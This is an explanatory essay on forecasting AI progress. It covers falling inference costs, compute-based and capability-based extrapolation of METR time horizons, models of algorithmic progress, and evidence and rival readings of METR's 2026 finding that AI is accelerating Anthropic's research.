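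Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that high costs do not last. Ord's analysis included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it could not show how quickly other models would match them at lower cost. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a capability that first appears at ten times the human cost would reach the human cost in 12 to 17 months. If costs fall 40% a year, the rate Zhu measured for list prices, it would take four and a half years. Epoch AI acknowledges that very small models may never become good general agents and that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the faster rate may not hold for real work.

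Businesses also pay people to check an agent's output. Suppose a job costs $10 in AI fees and $10 in checking. If the AI fee falls 13-fold in a year, the total falls from $20 to $10.77. Another 13-fold fall the following year saves only 71 cents more, unless agents become reliable enough to need less checking.

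## Extrapolating compute or extrapolating capability

The best AI models have improved partly because methods and hardware got better and partly because developers spent more money. A forecaster can use these causes to predict how much computation developers will use, then estimate the resulting capability. Alternatively, the forecaster can extrapolate from past capability directly, without modeling the causes.

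### From spending to task length

Developers spend money on chips and electricity to run the operations that train a model, and better methods improve the model more per operation. The trained model predicts text with a certain loss. After further training, it reaches certain scores on tests and can complete tasks of a certain length.

| Quantity | Unit | Length of record |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | Dollars | Decades for computing in general, since 2018 for OpenAI |
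| Training compute | Operations | Since 1952 |
| Effective compute | Operations at the efficiency of a reference date | Since 2012, from estimates |
| Prediction loss | Nats per token | Since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's published series |
| Test performance | Percentages or index points | Months to a few years for each test |
| Time horizon | Minutes of human work | Since 2019 |

Only spending and training compute have both a countable unit and a long record. Effective compute is also expressed in operations, but it has to be estimated. If methods have become six times as efficient in a year, 10^25 operations now are equivalent to 6 × 10^25 of last year's, and the factor of six depends on how one measures performance.

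Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that the cost of the leading training runs grows 3.5-fold. Better hardware makes the same computation about 30% cheaper each year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much. Together, these give fivefold growth in compute (3.5 × 1.43 = 5). On a logarithmic scale, more than three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending.

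Computing as a whole grew differently. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated the total stock of computing power in the United States and found that falling prices accounted for almost all of its growth. Prices can fall by 30% a year for decades, but no company's investors can sustain spending that grows 3.5-fold a year for long, because it rises more than 500-fold in five years.

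### Starting from compute

Anyone with access to a company's accounts can count its chips, megawatts and dollars without choosing a benchmark or a statistical model. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a company's compute in two years depends largely on the contracts it is signing now. Forecasters can also study in advance what limits compute growth, including power supplies, chip factories and investors' willingness to keep funding it. OpenAI has projected its compute spending to 2030, but nobody could draw up a comparable plan for a benchmark score.

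The compute record is less steady than this suggests. Douglas and Verstyuk quote an earlier survey by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, which found that the compute behind milestone models doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022. Someone in 2010 who extended the 58-year trend would have predicted eight doublings over the next twelve years, a factor of 256. Compute actually doubled 24 times, a factor of nearly 17 million. Few capability forecasts have missed by so much. The units were sound and the record was long, but the trend broke because developers began to spend far more on each model.

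Spending also depends on the capability it is supposed to predict, since better models earn more revenue and revenue pays for compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up even if each company's growth rate stayed the same.

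The strongest objection to forecasting capability from compute is that even a perfect forecast of compute would leave the conversion into capability uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to sixfold a year, which compounds to a factor of between 81 and about 1,300 over four years.

Kaplan supplied strong evidence for this objection in December 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The long-run trend pointed to roughly 10^27 for the largest models of that spring. At sixfold a year, algorithmic progress makes up for a tenfold shortfall in operations in about 15 months.

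Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion of Kaplan's figures, the commenter Vladimir Nesov halved his estimate of the number of chips used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations, on the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nesov also points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, so the largest ones may have used more. Outsiders therefore have to guess at training compute, although it could in principle be counted.

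Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the rest of his account, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. A company can train a leading model with modest compute after using far more on the experiments that made it possible.

### Starting from capability

A capability record already includes everything that algorithms contributed, whether or not anyone measured it. It is also closer than a compute record to what people want to know. Many readers would like to know whether a company's agents will be able to finish a month's work in 2028, while few care how many operations the company will perform that year.

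In 2026, extrapolating capability would have matched the evidence better than extrapolating compute. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 made capability look less dependent on compute than people had believed, because companies found methods, such as reinforcement learning, that raised capability using a fraction of the total training compute. Extending the trend in time horizons from those two years would have included that gain, which a forecast from training compute would have missed.

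A trend over time may last only as long as the growth in effort behind it. Compute grew quickly throughout the period in which METR's time horizons grew, so nobody has observed how horizons change when compute is constant. A shortage of power or money would not show up in the horizon trend until models trained after the shortage appeared.

### If the growth of compute halved

The two approaches can be combined by using past capability to work out how much a given amount of compute is worth. Let h be the time horizon, C training compute and A the algorithmic multiplier, so that effective compute is AC. If the logarithm of h rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then

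ln h = constant + γ(ln A + ln C),

and the logarithmic growth rates follow

g_h = γ(g_A + g_C).

Recent growth rates give an estimate of γ. Horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, so g_h is ln 10, or 2.30. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, g_C is 1.50 and g_A is 1.79. γ is then 2.30/3.30, or about 0.70, so a tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon fivefold.

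Suppose the growth rate of compute halves to 0.75, or 2.1-fold a year. This would happen if growth in spending slowed from about threefold to 1.5-fold a year while hardware kept improving. With algorithmic progress unchanged, horizons grow at 0.70 × (0.75 + 1.79) = 1.78 a year, and the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 4.7. If algorithmic progress is threefold instead of sixfold, and γ is estimated again, the doubling time is 5.1 months.

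But algorithmic progress would probably not stay the same, because researchers test ideas by running experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model in which the compute devoted to experiments, E, drives the discovery of better algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. The exponent β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ how much extra experiments help. Algorithms can improve at a constant rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so that λg_E = βg_A and

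g_A = (λ/β) · g_E.

If experiments and training runs take constant shares of a company's compute, then g_E = g_C and

g_h = γ(1 + λ/β) · g_C.

Horizon growth is now proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Algorithms take time to adjust, but Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of the adjustment happens within months. They also sketch a version in which researchers' labour matters. The third row of the table assumes that labour and experiments have equal weight, that labour had been growing as fast as compute, and that it keeps growing at that rate after compute growth slows.

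| Assumption | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps its pace | 3.6 months | 10,000-fold |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | 4.7 months | 1,200-fold |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms depend on labour and experiments | 5.7 months | 350-fold |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms depend on experiments alone | 7.2 months | 100-fold |

The two models would differ even more if compute stopped growing entirely. Horizons would still double every 6.6 months in the model where algorithmic progress is independent of compute, but their growth would gradually stop in the model where progress comes only from experiments.

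γ is the least reliable number in this calculation. METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days corresponds to a g_h of 1.29, which gives a γ of only 0.39 if compute and algorithms grow at the same rates as before. The difference means that either each increase in effective compute now lengthens horizons more than it used to, or algorithms are improving much faster than sixfold a year. If γ is still 0.39 and algorithms account for the whole change, they must be improving about 80-fold a year. Halving compute growth would then have little effect, unless the algorithmic gains themselves depend on compute.

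### The 2025 forecast of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI. They estimated the company's compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. OpenAI's projections implied similar growth until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. On the old trend, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029, but in the slowdown scenario it would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay a one-month horizon by seven years.

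A slowdown in horizon growth delays distant milestones the most. If the growth rate halves on a certain date, the time remaining to each milestone doubles, so a milestone due one year after that date arrives a year late and one due five years after arrives five years late.

To check whether horizons follow a power law in compute, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their methods but differ in size. They inferred most of the models' horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families across about four orders of magnitude of compute, and for 95% after a correction for models that had too much or too little training data for their size. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, but they do not consider this decisive because it comes from only two families. With γ measured this way,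 any growth in horizons that compute cannot explain must come from algorithmic progress, which they put at about 3.5-fold a year.

The 2029 baseline now looks too late. Horizons were at about 40 hours in September 2026, so a working month of 167 hours is only about two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it around April 2027. The acceleration is also a problem for the theory, because under strict proportionality horizon growth can speed up only if compute growth does. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though growth in compute for experiments could still be part of the explanation.

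Whitfill and colleagues had identified a software-only singularity as the likely point of failure for their model, which excludes such a process and, they say, holds only until one begins. In a software-only singularity, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more compute. A slowdown in compute could still cause a large delay, but its size now depends on how much of researchers' work AI can do.

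### Compute and researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk tried to measure how much compute and people each contribute to AI progress. They needed a measure of progress with no upper limit, so they built an index, ASOTA (Aggregate State of the Art in Machine Learning), from 8,858 task-dataset combinations. It rises when someone improves on the best result for a combination or when researchers introduce a new combination. They compared it with counts of papers and patents, chess ratings and two older benchmarks.

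Their first model is a production function, an equation that economists use to relate inputs to output:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8.

K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant jobs, and A here stands for everything else that affects productivity. The exponent on labour comes from American research and development companies, where pay accounts for about 80% of the value they add. Under standard assumptions about competitive markets, this share equals the exponent on labour, so the exponents were not chosen to fit AI progress.

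With an exponent of 0.2, it takes five doublings of compute to double output. Compute doubled about every two years, and papers and patents about every ten, which matches that ratio. They match partly because this calculation ignores growth in the workforce. If the number of researchers also doubled every 20 years, output would double about every seven. The full model, which includes labour, accounts for 88% of the variation in papers but only 73% in the ASOTA index, which doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers.

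Douglas and Verstyuk hold AI's share of all computing constant in their calculation, but they suspect it grew. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

The second model is a scaling law, an experimental relation in which a system's performance rises as a power of the compute used to train it. Published exponents mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.15. Douglas and Verstyuk regard the similarity between 0.1 and their production function's 0.2 as support for their approach, though they note that a scaling law describes one kind of model on one task, while their production function describes a whole field. The similarity is also weak evidence because an exponent depends on the scale used to measure output. Squaring every value of Y, for example, would change 0.2 to 0.4. For the same reason, neither figure conflicts with the 0.70 for time horizons.

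The high weight on labour is more useful here, although it describes the whole research industry rather than AI companies, which spend unusually heavily on chips. If people contribute most of the progress, a technology that does their work could change its own rate of improvement. Douglas and Verstyuk left that effect for later research.

### When progress speeds up progress

Farmer and Lafond's random walk has a constant drift. A better solar panel does not design the next solar panel, so there was little reason to let the drift depend on how good the technology had already become. With AI there is. If y is the logarithm of capability, a simple version is

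y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + κ · y(t−1) + n(t),

where κ measures how much a higher level adds to the next year's progress. When κ is zero, this is the ordinary random walk. When κ is 0.2, the effect of a shock no longer stays constant but grows by 20% a year and roughly doubles in four years. The historical error formula would then be too narrow, and forecasts based on the average past drift would tend to be too low.

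Even a small amount of feedback can matter quickly. If horizons double in 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 23 months instead of 36. Mathematically, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, so some limit must slow the growth before then.

Feedback does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas also become harder to find. Suppose that labour L and experiments E jointly drive algorithmic progress, with a weight w on labour:

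dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · (E^(1−w) · L^w)^λ.

Suppose also that AI does the work, so that L grows as A^φ. If compute stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(wλφ − β).

Progress accelerates if wλφ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Whitfill and colleagues assume the answer by setting w to zero. No one has measured these exponents well enough to determine which case holds.

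In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so algorithms must supply the whole increase. With the growth rates used above, total growth must rise from 3.30 to 6.59, of which compute still contributes 1.50. Algorithmic progress then has to be 2.8 times as fast, close to Cotra's own estimate of 2.5 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase about eightfold, the square of 2.8. With Douglas and Verstyuk's weight of 0.8 on labour, a less than fourfold increase would be enough.

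Cotra gives a range of four- to ninefold to allow for some uncertainty about the speed-up, then raises it to perhaps tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold uplift. Cotra finds the match striking, but both numbers are rough, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

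METR had better evidence than staff impressions. For eleven weeks from August to October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

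Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check this finding. METR says that much of the redacted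 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed from current models.

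Most forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records to assume that AI would beat human researchers at open-ended month-long projects. The experts then gave a median probability of 20.5% to a threefold acceleration, and the forecasters gave 18%. Both groups thought a faster build-up of physical compute was unlikely and improvements made after pretraining were the most likely source of acceleration. They seem to have been right about the source, although METR's estimate is well short of threefold.

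### Other readings of the same data

The acceleration could be a delayed effect of reasoning training instead of the start of a feedback loop. The blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company's best ECI scores separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning, one might expect progress at four times the original pace. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have just scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI.

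This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since the earlier period already includes OpenAI's acceleration. It fits less well with METR's judgement about the cause, which METR based on evidence that nostalgebraist had not seen. A late start and help from AI could both have contributed.

A larger model may account for some of the rise. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos and then continued at the old rate, but says that unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. If so, the underlying pace has increased, but by less than the headline figure.

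Evidence from OpenAI suggests that experiments are a bottleneck. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) cites OpenAI's November report, in which researchers' use of AI tokens had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI were doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, it should also have a clear effect at OpenAI, whose models are almost as good. Researchers might be choosing better experiments instead of running more, which these counts would not show. But if compute limits research, one would expect code output to surge while the number of experiments stayed flat, and the growth of compute would still matter.

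### Forecasts from the assessment

The AI Futures Project drew the boldest conclusions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about equal to counting 80% of the extra pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). It then forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

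| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Straight line through recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential through the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

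Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods are far from independent. Nearly all use about a year of data from Anthropic, and several rely on staff reports or on METR's estimate. The dates also depend on the choice of scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, from ratings by the company's own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the February figure is set at 1%, a straight line in percentage points reaches 90% in late November 2027, while a straight line in log-odds reaches it in February 2027.

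A deeper problem with the full model's February 2027 forecast is that it relies on simulated futures that had a low probability in the model. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7-fold or more by November 2026 was below 4% even in the model's most aggressive version. Lifland and colleagues kept the futures in which it happened and looked at what followed. That is the right procedure if the model is sound and something unlikely occurred. But such a surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case its rare fast runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues examine possible errors in the model and reach no firm conclusion.

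The next year of data should help distinguish a one-time acceleration from a continuing one. AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If that pace holds, the index should gain about 29 points over the next year. If the pace doubles again smoothly over that year, the gain should be about 42 points.
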